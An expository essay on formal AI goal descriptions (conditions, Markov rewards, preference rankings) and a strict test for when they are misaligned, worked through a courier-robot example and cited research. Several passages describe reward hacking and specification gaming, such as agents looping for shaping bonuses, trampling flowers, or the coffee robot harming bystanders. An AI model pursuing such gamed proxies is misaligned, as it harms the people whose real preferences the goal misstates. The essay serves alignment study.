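# Formal descriptions of AI goals and whether they can express misaligned preferences

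## What a goal description is and what makes it misaligned

An AI system that chooses its own actions needs a standard for comparing courses of action. A goal description is a formal object that supplies this standard. It can be a condition to bring about ("the parcel is at the door"), an assignment of numbers to events, or a ranking of everything the system might do. Engineers sometimes write the description by hand and sometimes have a program infer it from what people do or say. Either way, the description can differ from what people want, and a capable system will then be effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

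In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) describes a very intelligent machine tasked with finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. The goal rules out harming the patient, but it leaves the machine free to steal resources, cover the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnap test subjects. Soares thinks intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, because a machine might work out exactly what its makers meant and have no motive to act on it, much as people who know why evolution made sex pleasurable still use contraceptives.

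In a smaller example, a courier robot has a parcel for a house and three possible plans. Fast delivers the parcel in 5 minutes but wrecks a flower bed. Careful delivers it in 10 minutes and damages nothing. Under Stay, the robot does not set out, so it takes 0 minutes, delivers nothing and damages nothing. The owner ranks Careful first, Stay second and Fast last, so she would rather go without the parcel than lose the flowers.

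### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the parcel is and whether the flower bed is intact. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as turning left or waiting. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the robot does in every state it may encounter. Fast, Careful and Stay are policies, described only by their results.

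A *reward* is the number that a single step (or state) earns. The *return* of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The same policy can turn out differently on different days, so the quantity to maximise is the expected return: the average over the ways things might go, each weighted by its probability. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call this the *value* of a policy and order policies by it. Nothing about value in this sense is moral. What people hold to be important, such as safety or fairness, is a *human value*, which is a different thing.

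Suppose a designer gives the robot 10 points at the minute the parcel arrives and nothing for anything else, with γ = 0.9 per minute. Fast has a value of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Careful has a value of 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, and Stay has a value of 0. If a gate on the Careful route is locked one day in five, and the robot fails to deliver on those days, the value of Careful falls to about 2.8. The flower bed doesn't affect the calculation in either case, so a robot that maximises this value drives through it.

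The owner's side of the comparison can be stated without numbers, as a *preference relation*, which ranks options by whether one is at least as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* follows the usual practice of taking "at least as good as", written ≽, as basic and defining the other relations from it. Somebody strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y) when x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, and is indifferent between them when x ≽ y and y ≽ x. A relation is complete if it compares every pair of options, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

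Real people violate both conditions. Somebody may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, without considering them equally bad. Others have circular preferences. If a ranking is orderly enough, a *utility function* can represent it by giving higher numbers to higher-ranked options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists in the tradition of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern took preference as the basic notion and constructed the function to reflect it.

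### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, which is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics, which is what the expressions refer to. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" differ in syntax but describe the same chase. In their account, rewards are the atoms of a goal, and values combine those atoms across time and possible outcomes. The meaning of both rewards and values is the preferences over policies that they refer to.

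Raising the 10 points in the courier's reward to 1,000 changes the three values to roughly 590, 349 and 0. Their ranking stays the same, so by Abel and Ho's standard the two rewards mean the same thing. This reflects a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that a utility function representing a preference is unique only up to rescaling and shifting.

Other changes of form look harmless but alter a goal's meaning. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds a bonus for every day on which she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also adds a matching penalty for getting slower, she can collect the most bonuses by repeatedly improving and slipping back, regardless of whether she meets her marathon goal.

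Their scheme suggests three kinds of goal description, though this split is used here for explanation and is not an established taxonomy. An *atomic description* states a goal in indivisible items: a target condition that holds or fails, or the reward for one step. For example, "The parcel is at the door" is atomic, and it holds under both Fast and Careful. A *value-based description* combines rewards or utilities over time and over chance into one value to maximise, as in the sums above. A *system-level description* either ranks whole policies, as in "Careful, then Stay, then Fast", or states a goal that an observer ascribes to a whole system, whether one agent or a group, based on its behaviour.

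This last category departs from Abel and Ho, who treat preferences over policies as part of the meaning of rewards and values, because they are what rewards and values refer to. Here a ranking of policies also counts as a description, because a designer can write one down, give it to a machine and get it wrong. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) provides some precedent. In its example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. The paper separates the question of what a task is from the question of which signal could convey it to him, and suggests that reward answers only the second. The task itself might be a set of acceptable policies, or an ordering in which Alice marks some policies as great, some as good and some as ones to avoid.

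Abel and colleagues count a reward function as realising a task when the values it gives, measured from the starting state, satisfy the task's constraints. They prove that for some tasks no reward of the standard kind does so. More generally, a description D *expresses* a preference relation ≽ over a set of options when, for every pair x and y in the set, D ranks x at least as high as y exactly if x ≽ y. D therefore preserves strict preferences and ties, and leaves a pair unranked wherever the relation does. By this test, the 10-point reward fully expresses a relation that ranks Fast above Careful and Careful above Stay. The reward is misaligned only because the owner does not hold those preferences.

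### Learning a description instead of writing it

The designer could add a penalty for damaging the flower bed, which would be enough when there are only three plans. Soares doubts that this fix scales. If a goal omits something people care about, the system has no reason to protect it, and a strong optimiser will often push the omitted quantity to an extreme to get slightly more of what the goal measures. If the designer forbids one bad plan, the system will look for another. Human goals are also complex and depend on context, so there is no obvious limit to what the designer would have to include.

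Soares compares the problem with recognising cats in video. Nobody can write down a formal criterion for a cat, yet engineers can train a program to recognise one. *Value learning* takes the same indirect approach to goals: a program infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still credits Soares with naming the problem. One common method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function that a person's observed behaviour would maximise. If an owner always walks round the flower bed, even when she is late, the program has evidence that she prefers not to cross it.

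Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the method assumes the person acts almost optimally, which is a poor fit for someone who is still learning. De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about much more than they can show through their actions. Even if the inference succeeds, it produces a reward function or a ranking, the same sort of object that a designer might have written directly, and it can be misaligned in the same ways.

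### When a description is misaligned

The research literature offers no settled test for misalignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers share a broad idea of value alignment, but their definitions vary and are often shallow, and some give no definition. Part of the difficulty is deciding what AI should align with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict; for example, a person may instruct a machine to do something that is bad for her.

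Preferences are the natural target for a formal definition because a goal description yields a ranking and a preference relation is also a ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the standard view, that an aligned system acts to satisfy its principal's preferences as far as possible, and argues against treating preferences as basic. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If a test checks only whether a courier robot's goal matches its owner's preferences, the robot could become aligned by persuading the owner to stop caring about flowers. This objection seems right, and it means that any such test can only establish agreement with the preferences people have at a given time, not whether they came by those preferences in an acceptable way.

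Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, announced an attempt to state the problem rigorously. His starting point is a condition on two utility functions, U_A for the AI and U_H for humanity. The AI is aligned over a set of choices if, for all x and y in the set,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Worley sets a different condition in the prose before the formula. The AI must prefer x to y wherever the human does, must never prefer x to y where the human prefers y to x, and may go either way where the human has no preference.

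Under the formula, the robot cannot have a preference where its owner is indifferent. Suppose the owner does not care whether the robot passes the flower bed on the left or on the right. Then U_H(left) ≤ U_H(right) and U_H(right) ≤ U_H(left) both hold, so the formula requires both inequalities for U_A as well, which means U_A(left) = U_A(right). The robot cannot prefer one side even to save a metre. The formula is also too permissive when the owner has a strict preference. If the owner strictly prefers Careful to Fast, the formula requires only that the robot score Careful at least as high as Fast, which allows a tie. A robot that assigns 0 to every plan therefore satisfies the formula for any owner.

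Replacing "less than or equal" with "less than" repairs both faults:

U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y).

The strict version requires the AI to share every strict preference of the human, but lets it rank options in any way when she is indifferent between them. Worley's formula is equivalent to the converse, that the human shares every strict preference of the AI, but only the strict version fits his prose.

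Worley himself thinks a decision-theoretic approach is too limited, partly because humanity may have no consistent utility function. The strict condition does not require one. A description is *misaligned* with a person, over a set of options, if she strictly prefers some option x to another option y and the description does not rank x strictly above y. This includes ranking y above x, tying them, or failing to compare them. Where she is indifferent or undecided between two options, the description may rank them in any way, so it can be aligned without expressing her preferences exactly.

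If her strict preferences run in a circle, every assignment of numbers is misaligned with her, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle. If two owners strictly disagree about a pair of plans, no description is aligned with both, so somebody must first decide whose preference counts or how to combine the two.

### The best option and the whole ranking

A goal description can rank the right plan first and still be misaligned. Suppose it ranks Careful first, Fast second and Stay last, but the owner prefers Stay to Fast. The robot normally takes the Careful route, as the owner wants. If somebody locks the gate, only Fast and Stay remain, so the robot chooses Fast and goes through the flowers.

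Abel and colleagues make the same point with a grid world that contains one goal square and one fire square. The task description "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't rank the others, so an agent that walks into the fire counts as no worse than one that idles at the start. Identifying only the best option can be enough for someone who can rely on getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that a person who must choose among five objects, and knows which one she likes best, need not rank the other four. The designer of a learning system often can't rely on getting the best policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that training moves through a series of policies and may stop well short of the best one, so the ranking of the other policies matters in practice.

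They therefore test the whole ranking, but with a weaker condition than the strict one. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie in either ranking does not count as a reversal. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for somebody who values the three rooms equally. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses her ranking, so that reward and hers are unhackable. But it scores cleaning only the kitchen the same as cleaning nothing, while she strictly prefers the clean kitchen, so it is misaligned under the strict condition. A reward that counts only the attic fails both tests because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together.

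For the courier, some of the possible rankings compare as follows ("=" marks a tie).

| Ranking in the description | Careful alone at the top? | Pairs in reverse order | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful > Stay > Fast | yes | none | aligned |
| Careful > Fast > Stay | yes | Stay and Fast | misaligned |
| Careful > Stay = Fast | yes | none | misaligned |
| Careful = Stay = Fast | no | none | misaligned |
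| Fast > Careful > Stay | no | Careful and Fast; Stay and Fast | misaligned |

There are thirteen complete rankings of three plans if ties are allowed. Three of them put Careful alone at the top, and four reverse none of the owner's preferences, but only one of the thirteen is aligned.

Some researchers consider only the top-ranked policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a stand-in reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour produced by a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If Stay is the courier's base policy and we ignore the correlation requirement, a description with Fast at the top counts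 as hackable, since the owner would have been better off had the robot not moved, but "Careful > Fast > Stay" does not.

That is a reasonable test of whether full optimisation would do damage, but a poor test of whether a description states the owner's preferences, so misalignment here covers every pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and that a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimisation. The condition used here is stricter still, so a misaligned description need not be dangerous.

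Ranking errors also differ in their effects. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models an algorithm that ranks items for a person who then picks one, with some chance of picking badly. Moving her top item out of first place lowers her expected utility, but swapping two of the items she values least can raise it by making her more likely to pick something good. In the paper's most fully worked case, she values only one item, and the best ranking for her keeps that item first and reverses the order of all the others. The paper calls this ranking misaligned. It is not misaligned under the strict condition, because she gets nothing from any of the other items and so has no strict preference among them for the algorithm to violate.

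## Atomic descriptions: conditions to bring about

The simplest goal description is a condition that a plan either meets or does not. Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions in a fully known and predictable world, uses goals of this kind. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gives the usual definition. A state is a set of facts, and so is a goal. An action is possible only when its preconditions are true, and it makes some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which every fact in the goal is true.

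For instance, the preconditions for putting the parcel down at the door are that the courier robot is at the door and is holding the parcel. The action makes "the parcel is at the door" true and "the robot is holding the parcel" false. If the goal is just that the parcel is at the door, it doesn't distinguish Fast from Careful, so the planning program needs some other way to choose. In the simplest version of the formalism, the best plan is the one with the fewest steps. If the route through the flower bed has fewer steps, the robot takes it because of a preference for short plans that the owner never stated.

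A condition can also cover more than the final state. *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* (Son, Pontelli and Baral) describes a robot that carries objects between locations. The robot's goals include visiting a certain location at some point and never holding an object for more than one step. The paper expresses these goals in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies a simpler case, a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. If "the flower bed is damaged" is an avoid condition, Fast fails even if the robot replants the flowers before it finishes. A plan still either satisfies conditions like these or doesn't.

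### Combining conditions with "and", "or" and "not"

Conditions are attractive partly because they combine easily, whereas behaviours, as Abel and Ho point out, do not. In their example, a rat takes one path when it wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and another when it wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals before planning its path.

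Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how a learning agent could do this. Their tasks all take place in the same world and differ only in which end states earn a high reward and which earn a low one. Combining two tasks then means combining their rewards at each end state:

- "A or B" pays the larger of the two rewards.
- "A and B" pays the smaller.
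- "Not A" pays the high reward plus the low reward, minus whatever A pays, which swaps high and low.

Suppose an agent collects coloured shapes and earns 2 points for a wanted object and 0 for an unwanted one. A blue circle earns 2 points if the task is "blue" and 0 if it is "square". It therefore earns 2 for "blue or square" and 0 for "blue and square". Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the rewards, which would give the blue circle 1 point for "blue and square" even though it isn't square.

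The agent also has to learn how to reach the right objects. An ordinary value function records only how good a state is for reaching the nearest goal. If the nearest blue object is a circle, an agent that has learned "collect blue objects" with such a function may not have learned how to reach a blue square further off. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a separate value for every possible end state, with a large penalty for stopping at any other. In a simple video game, their agent learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, with no further training. In a grid of four rooms, learning "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" was enough for 16 tasks.

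Four rooms give 16 tasks, one for each subset of the rooms, including the empty subset. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that every task in the algebra corresponds to exactly one set of goal end states. An agent therefore needs only two value functions, one for the task in which every end state is a goal and one for the task in which none is. For any other task, it looks up the goal end states in the first function and the remaining end states in the second.

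These results depend on actions having predictable effects. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that when actions have random effects, the best action can differ for each non-empty set of wanted end states, so with n end states there may be 2ⁿ − 1 cases to learn. They also tested robots that sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, and the combined policies fell further below the best possible return as slips became more common.

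The correspondence with sets matters more for misalignment than the savings in training do. Joining conditions with "and", "or" and "not" always produces a single set of wanted outcomes, however many conditions the designer uses. The designer can choose which outcomes belong to that set, but can only divide outcomes into wanted and unwanted.

### A condition as the whole ranking

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) examines what a goal implies about an agent's preferences. It argues that an agent with a goal need not prefer every outcome that meets the goal to every outcome that doesn't. Its example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get bananas only after a very long wait, get poor ones, or slip on a peel. It might also win the state lottery ten years later, whether or not it gets bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse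 for the monkey than many without, and a planner that considers only the bananas will often choose badly.

The courier has the same problem. If the robot has only a condition, it ranks all the plans that meet the condition above all the plans that don't, and treats the plans within each group as tied. The owner ranks Careful first, then Stay, then Fast.

| Condition | Plans that meet it | Resulting ranking | Owner's preference reversed |
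|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Fast, Careful | Fast = Careful > Stay | Stay over Fast |
| Undamaged | Careful, Stay | Careful = Stay > Fast | none |
| Delivered without damage ("and") | Careful | Careful > Stay = Fast | none |
| Delivered or undamaged | all three | Careful = Stay = Fast | none |

"Delivered" gives the same rank to two plans that the owner ranks far apart, and it reverses her preference for Stay over Fast. "Delivered without damage" does much better. It picks out the right plan and reverses none of her preferences, but it is still misaligned because it can't rank Stay above Fast.

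Rewording the condition would not help, because any condition sorts the three plans into at most two classes, those that meet it and those that don't, while the owner ranks them at three levels. A single condition can be aligned with a person only if she never strictly prefers one plan to a second and the second to a third, as in x ≻ y ≻ z.

The missing comparison matters when a locked gate makes Careful impossible. Neither Fast nor Stay meets "delivered without damage", and Wellman and Doyle note that a goal gives a planner no guidance when no plan can achieve it. A typical program would report failure and leave the robot where it is. This owner wants that outcome, but the condition doesn't require it. A designer could add the fallback "if all else fails, deliver anyway" without contradicting the condition.

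Using probabilities allows finer distinctions. Wellman and Doyle mention chess, where a program can judge a position by the probability of winning from it, even though winning is all or nothing. If the gate is locked one day in five, Careful delivers the parcel with probability 0.8, Fast with probability 1 and Stay with probability 0. The robot now has three grades instead of two, but "delivered" ranks Fast first, Careful second and Stay last. Under "delivered without damage", the probabilities are 0.8 for Careful and 0 for the other two, so Stay and Fast remain tied.

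### Other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle propose a weaker reading, on which a goal is something the agent prefers to its opposite, *other things being equal*. To make this exact, they describe each outcome in two parts: whether the condition γ holds, and everything else, β. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≽ (not γ, β)

for every β that can occur both with γ and without it. It is a *strict goal* if at least one of these preferences is strict.

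The test needs one more plan to work properly on the courier. In this plan, Botch, the robot drives into the flower bed, gets stuck and gives up after 7 minutes. Suppose the owner ranks Botch last, and we describe each plan only by whether the parcel arrives and whether the flowers survive. The test then compares Careful with Stay, where the flowers are intact, and Fast with Botch, where they are ruined. The owner prefers the delivery in both cases. The test never compares Fast with Stay, because those two differ in the flowers as well as the parcel. So "delivered" is a strict goal of the owner, even though she would rather have no parcel than the one Fast brings.

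This seems to me­an the right thing by "goal" in ordinary speech.

 Somebody who asks for a parcel is not announcing that she would accept any cost to get it.

Whether a condition counts as a goal depends on how one describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a raincoat, which a person prefers to wear in the rain but not in dry weather. If the description treats the coat and the rain as separate attributes, wearing the coat is not a goal, because the preference flips when the rain stops. They then construct an equally complete description in which outcomes that differ only in the coat are all rainy, so wearing the coat is a goal. In the courier example, if the description includes the minutes, no two plans match in everything except delivery. There is then nothing to compare, and "delivered" is no longer a strict goal. One of Wellman and Doyle's remedies is to look for a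 more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry".

Breaking a goal into parts is also risky. Suppose the owner wants the gate unlocked with a guard beside it, but would rather have it locked than unlocked and unguarded. Then "unlocked and guarded" can be a goal of hers even though "unlocked" is not. A planner that unlocks the gate and then fails to find a guard leaves her worse off than before. Wellman and Doyle prove that a combined condition can be a goal when its parts are not, which undermines the common planning technique of pursuing the parts one at a time.

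Several goals together give a partial ranking. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it meets every goal the other meets and they agree on everything the goals leave out. With the goals "delivered" and "undamaged", Careful ranks highest and Botch lowest, but Stay and Fast have no order because each meets a goal the other fails. Wellman and Doyle show that, when every combination of attributes is possible, this ranking contains exactly the comparisons on which all agents with those goals must agree. Another owner with the same two goals could be willing to sacrifice the flowers for the parcel, so the goals can't rank Stay against Fast unless someone specifies how much each goal counts.

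Son and colleagues handle such conflicts with priorities. They describe a traveller from New York to San Francisco who wants to arrive quickly and spend little. If she has no priority between the two, their system accepts any plan that satisfies as many of her wishes as can be satisfied together. For the courier with a locked gate, that would make both Fast and Stay acceptable. If "undamaged" takes priority over "delivered", the ranking becomes Careful, Stay, Fast, Botch, which matches the owner's. So the two-class limit applies to a single condition, and an ordered list of conditions can produce more than two classes. But the owner has to supply the order, because it expresses a preference that the conditions alone do not.

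The condition "delivered" becomes misaligned when a planner drops "other things being equal" and treats the condition as the whole objective. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent for coffee might treat killing everyone in line at the coffee shop as acceptable. The person does want coffee, but the robot wrongly treats everything the goal omits as unimportant.

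Their own approach is to search for plans with few side effects, and they define harmful side effects by how a plan affects the agency of others in the same environment. This could protect many things that nobody thought to list. It might not protect the flower bed if the owner only likes to look at it and the damage doesn't stop anyone from doing anything.

### Target states and success metrics

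The word "goal" can mean a *target state*, which an agent's actions aim to bring about, or a *success metric*, which is a quantity that measures how well things are going. If the courier robot learns by trial and error, the 10 points for a delivery are the success metric. The target state is whatever the trained robot steers towards. The designer hopes this will be a parcel at the door, but if every door in training had a doormat, the robot may have learned to put parcels on doormats.

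This differs from the distinction between ends and means. For the courier, reaching the gate is a means and delivering the parcel is an end, but both are target states. Utility functions in economics make the two senses easy to confuse, because they represent which states a person wants and are also the quantity she maximises.

The same condition can serve as a planning goal or as the basis for a reward function. Rani and colleagues convert a goal into a reward function by giving the robot an extra action that ends the task, and a positive reward for ending it when the goal's facts are true. The reward is discounted over time, so finishing sooner earns more. The courier's 10-point reward is essentially this method applied to "delivered", but it ranks the plans differently from the condition. The condition ties Fast with Careful, whereas the reward gives them about 5.9 and 3.5, because the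 translation has added a preference for speed.

Their formula can go wrong more seriously when the goal contains several facts. In their explanation, the robot earns a reward only if the whole goal is satisfied, but the formula gives a separate reward for each fact that is true at the end. Take the facts "the parcel is at the door" and "the flower bed is intact", at 10 points each, with γ = 0.9 per minute. The flowers are intact at the start, so a robot that stops immediately earns 10. Careful earns 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7.0, and Fast earns about 5.9, so the best policy is to stop immediately. Giving only the smaller of the two rewards, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues do for "and", fixes the problem, because Careful then earns about 3.5 and the others earn nothing.

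### How well people write goals and rewards

Researchers often assume that ordinary people will find goals easier to specify than reward functions. Rani and colleagues tested this with 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger without running out of charge. Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance.

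Half of the participants watched videos of a behaviour and then tried to specify it as both a goal and a reward function. They specified the goal by listing the facts to achieve, and the reward function by filling in a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. The researchers counted a reward function as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video.

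Only about 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. The most common mistake was to include facts that were true only during the plan, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. This makes the goal incorrect, because every fact in the list must be true at the same time. In a reward function, a few points for picking up the suitcase may leave the best behaviour unchanged. The participants' lists would often have made sense as conditions to meet over the course of the plan, but the format only allowed them to describe how it should end.

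Two follow-ups suggest much of the gap came from how the task was presented. When new videos highlighted the facts that became false, 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions were correct, though only five people took part. In a version of the suitcase task where participants scored only facts, not actions, 15 people got 67% right in both forms. The study is therefore evidence against the assumption that people are better at writing goals than rewards, but it gives little reason to think they are better at writing rewards.

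The other half of the main group saw a goal or a reward function and chose which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions. The difference was not significant.

Participants strongly preferred goals to reward functions. In the writing task, 87% found goals easier and 73% found them more intuitive. Reward functions took about 1.8 times as long to write, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Participants made more mistakes with goals at first, but a designer who relied on how confident they felt would still have chosen goals.

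Rani and colleagues call their results preliminary, and larger or less predictable tasks could well change them. Their accuracy measure also covers only the best behaviour, so "delivered without damage" would have passed as a description of Careful, even though it ranks Stay and Fast equally.

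## Value-based descriptions: how rewards combine and what they cannot say

Numbers allow finer distinctions than a single condition, which is either met or not. Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for delivering the parcel, but deducts half a point for every minute it is out and 12 points if it damages the flower bed.

| Plan | Delivery | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
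| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | +10 | −2.5 | −12 | −4.5 |

The totals match the owner's ranking, so this reward is aligned with her over the three plans. The totals use a discount factor γ of 1, so a point counts the same whenever it arrives.

The discount γ is as much a part of the description as the points are. With γ = 0.9 per minute, Careful is worth only about 0.2, because the delivery points come at the end and are discounted more than the time penalties, which start at once. With γ = 0.85 it is worth about −0.7, so Stay ranks first and the robot never sets out, even though the rewards are the same.

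### What the numbers mean

Any damage penalty above 7.5 puts Fast below Stay, so penalties of 8, 12 and 20 all rank the three plans the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose the robot could toss a weighted coin, taking Careful on heads and Fast on tails. This gamble beats Stay if the chance of heads is above about 0.47 with a penalty of 12, or above about 0.71 with a penalty of 20. The owner could therefore set the penalty by stating the lowest chance of heads she would accept.

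John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a general theorem on this idea in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate it for an agent's histories, meaning the sequences of what it observes and does. The options are gambles over histories, and the preference relation has to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: the person compares every pair of gambles, if only to call them equally good.
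- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes her preference between them. If the owner prefers Careful to Stay, she also prefers a coin toss between Careful and Fast to a coin toss between Stay and Fast.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, then at some odds she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C.

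According to the theorem, a relation ≽ satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, and the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The numbers in the table can be derived from the break-even odds. If Careful, the best plan, has a utility of 1 and Fast, the worst, has a utility of 0, then Stay's utility is the probability of heads at which the owner is indifferent between Stay and the gamble, about 0.47. Multiplying these utilities by 9.5 and subtracting 4.5 gives the totals in the table, which are 5 for Careful, −4.5 for Fast and 0 for Stay. A change of this form, u′ = au + b with a above zero, is called *positive affine* and leaves every preference as it was.

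But the shift b has to apply to the whole run, not to each step. If the designer adds 1 point to every minute, the robot now earns half a point per minute for being out. Careful rises to 15 and Fast to 0.5, while Stay remains at 0, so Fast overtakes Stay. Bowling and colleagues' uniqueness result for step-by-step rewards therefore allows scaling but no shift.

Designers often want to add points along the way, because a robot that earns nothing until the parcel arrives may take a long time to learn. Suppose the courier earns 3 extra points whenever it reaches the gate. Each trip away from the gate and back takes two minutes, so the courier loses 1 point and earns 3, and the best policy is to go back and forth forever. The marathon runner with her daily bonus has the same problem.

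*Potential-based reward shaping*, which Abel and Ho trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, avoids it. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each step from s to the next state s′ a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses are

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero wherever a run ends. All policies start from the same state, so all their values shift by the same amount. If the gate has a potential of 3, everywhere else has 0 and γ is 1, the robot gains 3 points on reaching the gate and loses 3 on leaving it. Going back and forth then earns nothing. Abel and Ho present the result as one about the best behaviour, but the cancellation protects the whole ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*,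 also note.

### Rewards without memory

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish this by itself, because it assigns utilities to whole histories rather than to individual steps. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always convert such a utility into rewards by making each step's reward equal to what that step adds to the utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a limited agent may be unable to remember or compute.

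Reinforcement learning normally uses something simpler, a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The courier's reward is Markov because each charge depends only on what happens in that minute. Markov rewards are attractive largely because a program can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, a method known as dynamic programming.

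Abel and colleagues examined what Markov rewards can convey by considering three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which must have a higher value than every other policy. In the strict version the acceptable policies must also tie with each other.
- A partial ordering of policies.
- A partial ordering of *trajectories*, which are individual runs of a fixed length. Their example is a task of safely reaching a goal in under thirty steps, or else just reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

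For each kind, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can convey. The simplest failure takes only two states and two actions.

Suppose the courier now delivers to two neighbouring houses every day, always number 1 and then number 2, and can leave each parcel to the left or the right of the door. The owner of the houses wants both parcels on the same side and doesn't mind which. Of the four possible policies, she prefers LL and RR to LR and RL.

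The side the robot chooses has no effect on which house comes next, so every policy visits both houses equally often and at the same times. The value of a policy is therefore a sum of one term per house. Write V(LL) for the value of LL, f₁(L) for the discounted total that the reward gives for going left at number 1, and so on. Then

V(LL) + V(RR) = f₁(L) + f₂(L) + f₁(R) + f₂(R) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If LL and RR each had a higher value than both LR and RL, the left sum would be larger than the right sum. The two sums are equal, so no Markov reward gives the owner what she wants, whatever its numbers or the discount.

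Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the robot must act differently in the two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction. Rewards cannot express any of these tasks because how good an action is depends on what the robot does in other states.

A wish for at least one parcel on the left is easier to convey. The designer can give one point for each parcel on the left, which puts RR last. But no Markov reward can make LL, LR and RL tie for first place without RR tying too, because LL and LR tie only if the side makes no difference at number 2, and LL and RL tie only if it makes none at number 1. If the owner is indifferent among the three acceptable policies, the one-point reward doesn't express her preferences exactly, but it is still aligned with her because it is consistent with every strict preference she has.

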